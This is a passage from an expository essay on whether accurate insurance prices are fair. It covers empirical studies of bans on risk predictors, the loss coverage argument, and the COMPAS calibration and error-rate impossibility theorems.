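The comparison depends on counting only the gains from the contract. Suppose each man has an income of 20,000. At the common price, both have 15,750 after paying for insurance. At risk-based prices, Charles has 15,000 and David 16,500. Anyone who cares about how well the men live, rather than how much they gain from this one transaction, will see the common price as the equal one. Pantin chooses the narrow measure to judge an insurance market without judging the whole economy. But the reason for treating Charles's disease as background is a moral one that a luck egalitarian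 would reject.

The principle also has the uncomfortable implication that insurers should overcharge the sick. Risk-based prices come closer to equal gains than a common price does, but exactly equal gains would require Charles to pay 187.50 more than he is expected to cost, so that David could pay less than his own cost. Competition would prevent this, since a rival could offer Charles cover for 5,000, and it would be odd to regret that as a loss for equality.

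By measuring gains in money, Pantin also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to every customer. But if Charles's illness has made him poorer, a dollar may matter more to him. He may also be able to pay less for insurance, in which case his measured gain would understate the relief he gets from being insured.

Risk-based prices also don't always divide the money gains more equally. They do in this example because Charles values insurance much more than David does. But insurance removes uncertainty, and people almost certain to need expensive care face little of it. Suppose two people each have 100 and value wealth at its square root. One has a 90% chance of losing everything and would pay 99 for full cover. The other has a 70% chance and would pay 91. A common price of 80 gives them gains of 19 and 11, while accurate prices of 90 and 70 give them 9 and 21. The common price therefore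 divides the gains more equally, even by Pantin's measure. This happens only when losses are very likely, as they are for many people with chronic illnesses.

### Taxes or insurance rules

Pantin accepts that society may owe Charles help with his bad luck, but thinks taxes should usually fund it. The common price leaves Charles 750 better off and David 750 worse off than risk-based prices do. As in Daniels's bookkeeping, the result would be the same if the insurer charged by risk and the government moved 750 from David to Charles. The remaining dispute is over whether the government would make the transfer, how well it could calculate the amount, and whether voters should see it.

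Logue and Avraham agree that taxes are the best tool for reducing differences in income, because tax authorities can measure income well. They argue that taxes work less well for genetic risk. To compensate people with the Huntington's gene through taxes, a government would have to find out who has it and estimate how much it adds to their lifetime medical costs. If the law forbids insurers to use the gene, no official has to do either. Insurers pay the claims as they arise and spread the cost over all their customers, which Logue and Avraham call an "invisible redistributive hand". For example, if one customer in 10,000 has a gene that adds 500,000 to lifetime costs, each customer pays about 50 more over a lifetime.

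They also acknowledge that the method covers medical bills but not the suffering or the lost years, for which a tax-funded payment could compensate. They warn that adverse selection may follow once people can learn whether they have the gene, especially if it is common and costly. The burden may also fall arbitrarily, they say, because a company with many carriers among its customers would have to charge more than one with few.

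Pantin grants that insurance rules may work better than taxes for severe, unchosen disadvantages that a government would find hard to measure, but does not think this justifies a general ban on accurate prices. A badly chosen ban can take money from the poor, as the wildfire example shows. Pantin also worries that politicians may prefer insurance rules because the rules make redistribution less obvious, and that using markets in this way weakens democratic consent and makes contracts less voluntary. One objection is that people with expensive diseases need cover now, and a tax-funded payment does nothing for them if no legislature will pass it. Pantin admits that leaving the matter to taxes is unsatisfying when legislatures seem unable to act, and that charging people more for their race, sex or genes would feel cruel.

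### From an accurate price to a fair one

Daniels, Heath and Pantin could all accept that Charles will cost 5,000 and David 3,500. A libertarian would charge those amounts because each man owns his advantages, and Pantin would charge them because doing so divides a joint gain more equally. Daniels would have the healthy help pay for Charles's care because illness limits his opportunities. If a better model raised the estimate for Charles to 5,200, the amounts would change, but none of them would have a reason to change their view of who should pay.

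Facts can still change a moral conclusion once someone has a theory to apply to them. Evidence that genes decide which smokers fall ill matters a great deal to a luck egalitarian and hardly at all to a libertarian. Evidence that customers do not understand their contracts matters most to someone who bases fairness on consent. Insurers who say their prices are fair because they are accurate therefore rely on a theory of justice, as their critics do, and have to defend it as one.

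## What happened where accurate predictors were banned, 1993 to 2026

Anyone who wants to stop insurers from pricing by risk needs to know whether people would still buy insurance. Economic theory had shown that charging everyone the same price can drive low-risk customers out of a market, and that the damage could be large or small. Researchers could measure this damage from the 1990s, because American states, American employers and the European Union began to limit how closely prices could follow risk.

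### One price for health insurance in New York

In April 1993 New York introduced strict community rating. Insurers had to accept every individual and small employer that applied for health insurance, and could vary a policy's price only by region, type of market and whether it covered one person or a family. *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?* (Buchmueller and DiNardo, 2002) compared New York with Pennsylvania, which had no such reform, and with Connecticut, where insurers could still charge small employers according to their workers' age and sex.

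In New York, premiums rose by at least 20% for 40% of individual policyholders and fell by at least 20% for 18%. Mutual of Omaha raised its rates for single men under 30 by 170%. Over the next two years, enrolment in the two regulated markets fell by 2.4% and the insured population grew older, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. But enrolment had already fallen by 8.6% in the six months before the reform, and the insured population aged in much the same way in Pennsylvania and Connecticut.

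To separate the reform's effect from these trends, Buchmueller and DiNardo used survey data for 1991 to 1996. They compared the change in cover among New York's self-employed and small-firm workers with the change among workers at large firms, which the law did not regulate, and then made the same comparison in the other two states. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of just under three percentage points.

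Small firms did change the kind of insurance they bought. The share of insured small firms that offered a health maintenance organisation (HMO), a cheaper plan that restricts the choice of doctors and treatments, more than doubled, rising about 23 percentage points more than in the other two states. This fits the model in which low-risk customers respond to a common price by taking less cover rather than none. A count of insured people would not show this loss of cover.

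### Larger losses in other estimates

Clemens (2014) found in *Regulatory Redistribution in the Market for Health Insurance* that, within three years of adopting community rating, a group of states had private coverage rates about eight percentage points lower than comparable markets elsewhere. Clemens argues that earlier researchers missed this because they averaged the effect over several years, while the losses grew from year to year.

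Timing may not fully explain the disagreement. If cover in New York had fallen steadily to eight points below its neighbours by the third year, the average fall would have been about five points, which is outside Buchmueller and DiNardo's margin of error. Clemens also studied more states and used different comparison markets. So the evidence is unsettled even for the best-studied ban.

Clemens's explanation of why the damage varies is more useful than either single estimate. In his example, 300 people have expected medical costs of 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000, and differ in how much more than that they will pay to be insured. An insurer's expenses are 1,300 per policy. When insurers base each person's price on expected costs, 67% of people buy insurance. When insurers must charge everyone the same price, the market shrinks until only 3% are insured, all of them from the most expensive group. But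 if a public scheme covers the 20 people with expected costs of 10,000, 52% of the population buys private insurance at the common price.

A few very expensive customers therefore cause most of the decline in private cover under community rating. When states with community rating later expanded Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes or with disabilities, private cover recovered. Clemens found that it recovered most where the expansion had mainly reached unhealthy adults.

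### Waiting to buy, and having to buy

A common price is harder to sustain if healthy people can wait until they are ill to buy insurance. Curto (2022) studied policies that supplement Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people, by comparing people who lived within 25 miles of a border between states with different rules. In Connecticut, Maine and New York, insurers had to accept applicants at a common price. In six neighbouring states, they had to accept new customers during an initial enrolment period and then renew their policies. Curto found that the rules in the first three states led to substantial adverse selection. The comparison does not separate the effect of the common price from the effect of having to accept people who had waited.

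Massachusetts also had community rating, and from 2007 it made most adults buy health insurance or pay a penalty. Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2013), in *Adverse Selection and an Individual Mandate*, compared the state with others before and after this change. Premiums and average claims in the individual market both fell, which suggests that the people who joined were healthier than those already insured. Hackmann and colleagues valued the reduction in adverse selection at $335 per person per year, and the fall in insurers' profit margins at another $107. Together, the two gains equaled 8.4% of insurers' spending on medical care.

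The $335 is also a rough estimate of the loss from charging sick and healthy people the same price while buying insurance was voluntary. Massachusetts recovered that loss without letting insurers charge the sick more. Hackmann and colleagues estimated that the best penalty would be $2,190 a year, higher than the one the state chose, and that nearly everyone would then be insured.

### The collapse of Harvard's generous plan

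The clearest example of a price spiral comes from Harvard University, which offered its staff several HMOs and a more expensive plan with a wider choice of doctors. Harvard had long paid much of the difference in price. From 1995 it paid the same amount towards every plan, so employees who wanted the more expensive one had to pay the full difference themselves. Cutler and Reber (1998) studied the effects in *Paying for Health Insurance*. The table covers families who moved to the new rule in 1995, with costs in 1995 dollars for employees on middle salaries.

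| Year | Extra yearly cost of the generous plan | Share of families choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $519 | 25% |
| 1995 | $1,017 | 21% |
| 1996 | $2,167 | 14% |
| 1997 | Plan withdrawn | – |

Two unions did not accept the new rule until 1996, which gave Cutler and Reber a comparison group. The generous plan's share of those unions' families stayed at 11% in 1995, so the fall in the table was not part of a wider trend.

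The new rule caused the first rise in cost, and adverse selection caused much of the second. People who left the plan at the end of 1995 had spent 20% less that year than its average member, and those who stayed had spent 11% more. The insurer lost money, raised the premium by about 16% above inflation and lost more members. Harvard and the insurer then agreed to close the plan.

Harvard knew its employees' ages, and age explained a large part of the selection, but Harvard did not vary its contribution by age. Cutler and Reber observe that the effect was the same as if nobody had known the ages. The case therefore directly tests what an organisation loses by setting aside a predictor it already has. Cutler and Reber estimate the loss at $100 to $165 per insured worker per year, or 2 to 4% of spending on premiums. The estimate assumes that the HMOs saved about 10% of medical costs, which would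 make the old subsidy close to ideal, and it depends on how much the sickest employees valued the plan.

The reform also made insurers compete harder, and Harvard's premiums fell by 5 to 8%. Harvard saved more than its employees lost from selection, but most of the saving came out of insurers' profits, so society as a whole did not gain from it.

The generous plan disappeared, but its members did not become uninsured. Only 1 to 2% of employees dropped Harvard's insurance in a year, and higher premiums barely changed that share. A 1% rise in a plan's total premium cut its enrolment by about 2%. People switch plans much more readily than they drop insurance, which helps explain how Harvard could lose a plan within three years while New York's coverage rate hardly moved.

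Cutler and Reber recommended that employers predict each member's costs and pay more towards plans with sicker members, much as a regulator can transfer money between insurers. Employees would then face only the real difference in cost between plans.

### Huntington's disease and long-term care

Genetic tests give insurance customers unusually good information about their own risk. A person with one parent who has Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of developing it, and since 1993 they have been able to take a test that shows whether they will. The disease disables people for many years before it kills them. In *Genetic Adverse Selection* (2009), Oster, Shoulson and colleagues studied whether people at risk buy more long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing at home or in an institution.

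American insurers rejected applicants who already had a diagnosis, but did not ask about genetic risk or family history on their application forms. A healthy carrier could therefore buy a policy at the ordinary price without lying. Oster and colleagues estimated that a policy returned an average of 82 cents per dollar of premium, but $2.40 for a 40-year-old with a 50% risk of the disease and nearly $4 for a known carrier.

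Oster and colleagues used a study of about 1,000 people who had an affected parent and had not taken the test when they joined. Researchers interviewed them about every nine months. Long-term care insurance covered 10% of the general population, about 25% of the untested people at risk, and about 50% of those who had learned that they were carriers. Carriers were 30 percentage points more likely to have cover than people who had tested negative. The comparison with people who tested negative is the most convincing, since children inherit the mutation by chance, but it relies on the fewest people. Only 91 took the test during the study, and Oster and colleagues had to infer the results, which they could do for 67.

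This is strong adverse selection, yet it did little damage to the market, because only about one person in 10,000 has the disease. Oster and colleagues modelled a single insurer selling to ordinary customers and to a small high-risk group who knew they would need care. The insurer could serve both at one price as long as the high-risk group made up less than about 2.5% of the population, or 5% under a different assumption about demand. Above that share, it would abruptly raise the price and sell only to the high-risk group.

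The effect of banning insurers from seeing genetic information reverses at the same threshold. Below it, customers as a whole gain from the ban. Above it, ordinary customers lose their insurance and high-risk customers pay the full cost of their care anyway, so disclosure would help ordinary customers without hurting high-risk ones. Oster and colleagues estimated that if everyone eligible for the relevant tests had taken them, about 0.1% of people would have been in the high-risk group. That was far below the threshold, but the estimate covers only the tests available in 2009. The model also relies on the assumption that people with other genetic risks would behave like those at risk of Huntington's.

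### Laws on genetic tests

In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers from using genetic information but does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Canada's broader Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime to require a genetic test, or the results of one, as a condition of a contract. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law in 2020.

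Britain relies on a voluntary code between the government and the Association of British Insurers. Under the 2018 code, insurers may ask for predictive genetic test results only for Huntington's disease, and only when someone applies for more than £500,000 of life insurance. Australian life insurers adopted a similar moratorium in 2019, which let them use test results only for policies above certain limits, such as A$500,000 of life cover. In September 2024 the Australian government announced that it would replace the moratorium with a legal ban, and introduced a bill in 2025.

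The limits on policy size address the main danger that Oster and colleagues identified. A mutation carrier who can buy only a modest policy at the standard price cannot shift much cost to other customers, while most families can still get the cover they need. The rules also leave insurers with a less accurate predictor. Insurers in Britain and Canada may still ask about family history, so they can charge the child of a parent with Huntington's for a 50% risk without knowing whether the child's own risk is close to 0 or 100%.

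### Hidden information among French drivers

One way to test for adverse selection is to check whether, among people an insurer treats as identical, those who buy more cover have more accidents. Chiappori and Salanié did this with French car insurance in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (2000). They studied people who had been driving for less than three years, so that long accident records would not complicate the comparison. Using several statistical methods, they found no link between cover and accidents.

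New drivers may not know whether they are safer than the insurer expects. Cautious people may also both drive more carefully and buy more insurance, which would hide any tendency of dangerous drivers to buy more. Oster and colleagues describe similar offsetting effects in the ordinary market for long-term care insurance, where most studies had found little or no link between having insurance and needing care.

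*Asymmetric information in insurance*, by Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, later extended the test to a wider range of markets and found a positive link in a French dataset, which complicates the earlier French result. A positive link is hard to interpret, because either moral hazard or adverse selection could produce it.

The French insurers were free to use age, experience and type of car, so these studies measure only what customers knew beyond these factors. They suggest that a more accurate model would have prevented little adverse selection among new drivers. They cannot show what would have happened if the law had banned the predictors that insurers already used.

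### The European ban on pricing by sex

The European Union banned insurers from using one of those predictors, sex. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exception. In March 2011 the European Court of Justice held that an exception with no time limit defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment, and it ended the exception for new contracts from 21 December 2012. The Court did not dispute the statistics but, like the American Supreme Court in the pension cases, treated their accuracy as insufficient.

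Men and women can still pay different amounts on average under such a ban, because insurers can use the car, the mileage and the driver's job to set prices. Some of these may act as proxies, which are permitted variables that predict losses because they carry information about a forbidden one. British men have continued to pay more on average for car insurance than British women.

Suppose that men cost 800 a year to insure and women 400. Half of all drivers work in an occupation that is 80% male and half in one that is 80% female. If insurers may use occupation but not sex, they will charge drivers 720 in the first occupation and 480 in the second.

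| Driver | Price by sex | Price by occupation | Single price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, mostly male occupation | 800 | 720 | 600 |
| Man, mostly female occupation | 800 | 480 | 600 |
| Woman, mostly male occupation | 400 | 720 | 600 |
| Woman, mostly female occupation | 400 | 480 | 600 |

The average price gap between men and women falls from 400 to 144, so the proxy restores about a third of the original gap. Women in the mostly male occupation fare worst, paying 80% more than when insurers priced by sex. They also pay more than they would under a single price, although in this example their occupation has no effect on their driving.

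Insurers can also respond by changing the contracts they sell. Before the ruling, Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009) modelled a ban on using sex to price British annuities. At the time, British retirees had to turn most of their tax-favoured pension savings into an annuity but could choose what kind. According to Clemens, they found that changes in the contracts on offer would undo roughly half of the transfer from men to women that the ban would otherwise produce.

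An insurer could, for example, sell one annuity with level payments and another that starts lower and rises every year. The second is worth more to people who expect to live long, and more of those people are women, so the insurer can price the two differently without asking anyone's sex. In the earlier example of annuities bought with 100,000, a shared table moved about 11,100 from the average man to the average woman. If the choice of contracts undid half of that, about 5,550 would remain. A model predicts the halving, but it was calibrated to a market where hardly anyone could refuse to buy, so it is weak evidence about insurance that people can choose not to buy.

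### Loss coverage

The studies discussed so far count a fall in the number of insured people as a harm. The British actuary Guy Thomas objects that this ignores who those people are. If charging everyone the same price attracts high-risk people, insurance can pay for more losses even while fewer people buy it. In *Some Novel Perspectives on Risk Classification* (2007), he proposed judging pricing rules by loss coverage, the share of a population's expected losses that insurance compensates.

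The University of Kent's *Why insurance works better with some adverse selection* illustrates the idea with ten people. Eight have a 1% chance of a loss and two have a 4% chance, and every loss is the same size. The group's expected losses are therefore 0.16 (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.04).

| | Risk-based prices | Common price, mild selection | Common price, severe selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risks insured | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
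| High risks insured | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Average price per unit of cover | 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Expected losses compensated | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Loss coverage | 50% | 56% | 25% |

With mild selection, three low-risk people drop their insurance and one high-risk person buys it. Loss coverage rises because the high-risk person's expected loss equals that of four low-risk people. It rises even though the market shows the usual signs of failing, as the number of insured people falls from five to three and the average price almost doubles. With severe selection, all four low-risk buyers leave and no additional high-risk person joins, so loss coverage falls by half.

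Which of these outcomes follows a ban depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Hao, Macdonald and colleagues (2018), in *Insurance loss coverage and demand elasticities*, first assume that this elasticity, λ, is the same for everyone at every price. If μ is a group's probability of loss, π the price per unit of cover and τ the share who buy at a price equal to their own risk, then the share who buy at price π is

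τ(μ/π)^λ

Hao and colleagues proved that charging everyone the same price then gives higher loss coverage than risk-based prices when λ is below 1, the same when λ equals 1, and lower when λ is above 1. The next table applies the formula to a large population with the same mix of risks as the ten people. In this population, half of each group would buy at a price equal to their own risk.

| Elasticity | Common price | Low risks insured | High risks insured | Loss coverage |
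|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 35% | 71% | 53% |
| 1 | 0.025 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.030 | 10% | 77% | 43% |

When the price elasticity of demand differs between groups, a common price is sure to do at least as well as risk-based prices if two conditions hold. Elasticity must be below 1 in every group that pays more than its risk-based price, and the groups that pay less must respond to price at least as strongly as the others. If elasticity changes with price, the same conditions apply to each group's average elasticity between its risk-based price and the common price.

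Hao and colleagues collected estimates that support the first condition: 0.4 to 0.7 for American term life insurance, 0 to 0.2 for American health insurance and 0.35 to 0.5 for Australian health insurance. They knew of no evidence on the second condition but think it plausible, because insurance takes a larger share of a high-risk person's budget when it costs more. Thomas adds that insurers often refuse to cover the people at highest risk, so a ban could bring in many people who previously could not buy insurance at any price.

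The result also requires that many people go without insurance even at an accurate price. In the spiral example from the economic theory, everyone bought insurance at a price equal to their expected loss, so loss coverage started at 100% and a common price could only reduce it. Hao and colleagues argue that real markets are different, since only about half of American adults have individual life insurance.

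### Is more compensation better?

Economists usually judge a policy by welfare, meaning how well off people expect to be in their own judgment, and loss coverage can rise while welfare falls. In the ten-person example, suppose each loss is 100,000. One high-risk person refuses insurance at 4,000 but buys it at 3,000, so the cover is worth less to them than the 4,000 it costs to provide. The three low-risk people who leave had all been willing to pay at least 1,000, the cost of covering each of them. If willingness to pay is the measure, the common price has replaced three worthwhile policies with one worth less than it costs, even though loss coverage has risen from 50% to 56%.

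The Kent article replies that nobody can observe welfare, and that willingness to pay may reflect inattention, inertia or a poor grasp of probability. By contrast, records show which losses insurers have paid. The objection to Pantin's measure of gains also applies here, since someone who refuses cover at 4,000 may be too poor to buy it.

These replies weaken the case for the economists' measure but do not establish that loss coverage is the right one. Loss coverage counts a compensated loss the same whether it would have ruined the family or hardly troubled them, and it leaves out what low-risk people lose when they go without cover. Thomas himself would not try to maximise it for pet insurance, where the benefit to society is slight, and he accepts that a government might give extra weight to losses among disadvantaged people.

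The Kent article calls loss coverage "a matter of insurance arithmetic, not of ethics". Calculating it is arithmetic, but judging whether the common price is an improvement requires deciding whether insurance should compensate as many losses as possible or give people the cover they are willing to pay for.

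## Calibration or equal results for groups: the theorems of 2016 and the replies

Insurers and their critics had argued for more than a century about whether an accurate price could be unfair to a group. In 2016 a dispute about software used in American criminal courts raised the same question for machine learning. Researchers soon proved that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect predictor cannot be both calibrated within each group and equally prone to error in each.

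### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges may consult the score when deciding on bail or parole. Its maker, Northpointe, calculates the score from dozens of facts about the defendant, not including race.

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with records of who had reoffended within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as lower risk. *Algorithmic Fairness: Contemporary Ideas in the Insurance Context* (Dolman and Semenovich, 2018) describes the dispute that followed.

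Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reports that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data reoffended. Combining these base rates with ProPublica's error rates gives the following numbers for every 1,000 defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
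|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffended and had a higher-risk rating | 367 | 203 |
| Did not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| Did not reoffend but had a higher-risk rating | 220 | 140 |
| Share of higher-risk ratings followed by reoffending | 62% | 59% |

ProPublica compared the 220 with the 490, and the 140 with the 610. Northpointe looked at the last row, where the two groups are close. The two sides disagreed about what a fair score should achieve but, as Dolman and Semenovich observe, did not seriously disagree about the facts.

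### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova first published her explanation in October 2016. It uses four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but have a high-risk rating.
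- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but have a low-risk rating.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and pN(1 − FNR) of these have a high-risk rating. Another (1 − p)N × FPR people have a high-risk rating but do not reoffend. The definition of PPV implies that there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong high-risk ratings for every correct one, so

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

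Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = (p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR), the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the base rate. If PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups, the last two factors multiply to 0.467. A base rate of 50% makes the first factor 1, so the false positive rate is 46.7%. A base rate of 40% makes it two thirds, so the false positive rate is 31.1%.

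A court could equalise the false positive rates, but one of the other measures would then differ between the groups. The table shows the original case and the options that give both groups a false positive rate of 31.1%.

| Equal in both groups | Different between groups | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | FPR | 46.7% | 31.1% |
| FPR and FNR | PPV | 69.2% | 60% |
| FPR and PPV | FNR | 53.3% | 30% |

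In the second row, a high-risk rating is stronger evidence of reoffending in one group than in the other. In the third, the program misses more than half of the people who reoffend in the group with the higher base rate.

Some critics said ProPublica had set the cutoff for "higher risk" too low, at scores above four, and that seven would have been more suitable. Chouldechova found a large imbalance at seven as well. The equation holds for any cutoff, whether the ratings come from a computer or a human judge.

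How much the imbalance matters depends on what a court does with the rating. Chouldechova considered a rule that gives the maximum penalty to everyone with a high-risk rating and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With ProPublica's rates and penalties of one or three years, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 0.44 years (just over five months) more than white defendants who would not have reoffended. If a high rating brought extra help instead of punishment, these Black defendants would receive more help on average.

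### A theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* without dividing scores into high and low. The first condition they considered is that scores are calibrated within each group. The second, balance for the negative class, is that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group. The third, balance for the positive class, is the same requirement for people who do reoffend.

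Each condition has an appealing rationale. If the scores were not calibrated within groups, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same score differently. If people who do not reoffend had higher average scores in one group than in the other, those in the higher-scoring group would have done nothing to deserve the difference.

A short calculation shows why the conditions conflict. Let x be the average score of the people in a group who do not reoffend, y the average score of those who do, and g the difference y − x. The average score of the whole group is x + pg. If the scores are calibrated, this must equal the base rate p, so

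x = p(1 − g)

The two balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and y, and therefore the same g. The equation then gives them the same p, unless g equals 1, which happens only when everyone who reoffends has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. So all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Even with equal base rates, the easiest way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which doesn't help a judge distinguish between defendants.

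The equation also gives the size of the conflict. If g is 0.3 in both groups and the base rates are 51% and 39%, people who do not reoffend have average scores of 0.36 in the first group and 0.27 in the second. The gap shrinks as the base rates approach each other or as prediction improves. Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

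A court could leave calibrated scores alone and equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cutoff for Black defendants. This would follow the economists' advice to keep the prediction accurate and pursue equality in the decision. But the court would give different penalties to some Black and white defendants with the same score, even though calibration implies that their groups reoffend equally often at that score. The theorems do not rule this out. Kleinberg and colleagues said they did not intend to recommend a way to resolve the conflict.

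### The insurance version of the conflict

Fröhlich and Williamson think the theorems should not have been very surprising, because actuarial fairness and solidarity have long been in conflict in insurance. They pair actuarial fairness with calibration and solidarity with group parity.

The conflict between calibration and group parity, meaning equal average scores across groups, follows directly from unequal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a different result, about calibration and balance conditions that compare only people with the same outcome. Scores can meet these balance conditions and still differ on average between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that parity is often neither feasible nor desirable when the aim is to assess risk.

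In insurance, however, balance comes close to parity, because accidents depend heavily on chance. In the earlier example of four groups of drivers, an insurer that rates by both age and area charges urban drivers 800 on average and rural drivers 400. Among drivers who have no crash during the year, the averages are 796 and 396. To equalise what crash-free drivers pay, the insurer would have to remove almost all of the difference between average urban and rural premiums. In the equation above, g is close to zero, so x is almost the same as p.

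Calibration also allows much more solidarity in insurance than most defenders of actuarial fairness want, since a single price that covers all claims is calibrated for the population as a whole. At the other extreme, billing each person for exactly their actual losses would also be calibrated, but it would not be insurance.

Parity is weaker than full solidarity, because men and women can pay the same average premium while sick people of both sexes pay far more than healthy ones. An insurer would eventually have to charge everyone the same only if it had to achieve parity for more and more groups.

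Fröhlich and Williamson suggest a compromise that requires a judgement about which traits people should be held responsible for and which they should not. Among people who share the same traits of the first kind, predictions could not depend on traits of the second kind. If people were held responsible for smoking but not for their sex, men and women with the same smoking habits would face the same distribution of prices.

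### Calibration as a by-product of training

Baumann (2025) observes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that developers usually train models to be accurate rather than fair. Training for accuracy tends to produce calibration within groups.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 people in some group a score of 40%, but 50% of them reoffend. Raising their score to 50% would reduce their average squared error from 0.26 to 0.25. If the model can distinguish this group from others, training will tend to raise the score. Training does not similarly tend to equalise false positive rates, because that would move the scores away from the observed frequencies and increase the error.

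In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (2019), Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved that a model with little excess risk must be close to calibrated within groups. Excess risk is the difference in average error between the model and the best possible predictor. With squared error, the average gap between the score and the outcome's frequency is at most the square root of the excess risk. The three also proved that, when base rates differ, a model close to the best predictor must violate both group parity and equal error rates.

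A developer who asks only for accuracy has therefore taken a side in the COMPAS dispute, probably without meaning to. Northpointe could show that its scores were roughly calibrated without sacrificing accuracy. A company that wanted to satisfy ProPublica would have had to add a requirement to the training or change the decisions afterwards, and then justify the loss of accuracy or the different cutoffs.

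The tendency towards calibration has limits, because the average error can be small even when the errors for a small group are large. If the excess risk is 0.0004, the average gap over the whole population is at most 2 percentage points. But for a group that makes up 4% of the population, the same excess risk allows an average gap of up to 10 points.

The result also requires the model to have the information that distinguishes the groups. The European insurer in the earlier example could use occupation but not sex, so its most accurate price for the mostly male occupation was 720. Men in that occupation cost the insurer 800 and women 400, so the price was not calibrated for either sex. A law that bars a predictor can therefore prevent the calibration that training would otherwise produce.

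### Coins and people

In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that a predictor can be perfectly fair and still violate all the popular statistical criteria except calibration within groups. In his thought experiment, people in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses each person's label as their score.

The table gives a version with 20 people in each room. The predictor predicts heads for every coin whose chance of heads is above one half, and the percentages are the expected results over many tosses.

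| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Ten at 80%, ten at 20% | Ten at 60%, ten at 40% |
| Share of all coins that land heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that prove correct | 80% | 60% |

The rooms have equal base rates, but every error rate is twice as high in Room B. Nobody in Room B has reason to complain of bias, because the predictor ignores the rooms and uses each coin's true chance of landing heads. It makes more mistakes there because the coins are closer to fair. If one room had more coins likely to land heads, the average predictions would also differ between the rooms, which would violate group parity. In both cases, a score of 60% means a 60% chance of heads.

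This is a good argument against treating unequal error rates as proof of unfairness, but a weaker one for calibration. Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, point out that Hedden arrived at calibration by eliminating the other criteria, and quote his remark that it is "just the only one left standing". Hedden added that if calibration failed, the same score would count as different evidence depending on a person's group.

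Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022). In Hedden's example, the predictor knows a fact about each person's coin. Most models instead predict what a person will do from records of how similar people behaved. Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins might still be necessary for people. Their objection resembles Abraham's claim that nobody has a true expected loss. Defendants don't come with a known chance of reoffending, and they can fairly ask why the court has grouped them with those particular people.

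The reply does not answer all of Hedden's argument. Even if people have no labelled chances, some populations are harder to predict than others, and that alone can make error rates differ. Someone who wants equal error rates for people would still have to explain why a difference matters when it comes from the difficulty of prediction rather than from bias.

The philosopher Lily Hu disputes that calibration gives a score the same meaning for everyone. A defendant belongs to many groups at once. A score of 60% might be correct on average for Black defendants and for women, while 70% of the young women with that score reoffend. Calibration by race would then be little guide to what the score means for a young Black woman. Calibration in every group she belongs to would require a perfect predictor, so Hu argues that people who rely on calibration by race have assumed an answer to the reference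 class problem.

Calibrated predictions can also be careless or deliberately unequal. Suppose half the men and half the women an insurer covers have a 2% chance of a crash costing 10,000, and the other half of each have a 10% chance. The insurer assesses each man's risk and charges him 200 or 1,000 accordingly, but charges every woman 600 without assessing her individually. Its prices are calibrated for both sexes, and men and women pay the same on average. But a safe woman pays three times as much as an equally safe man. Hedden's argument does not imply that these prices are fair, because he defended calibration only as a possible requirement of fairness, not as a guarantee of it.

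Dolman and Semenovich propose a criterion that would identify this problem. It requires people with the same underlying risk, rather than the same outcome, to pay the same average price in each group. Hedden's predictor passes this test. For people, however, an insurer would have to estimate the underlying risk, so the result would depend on the model that the test was meant to check.

### The case for calibration in premiums

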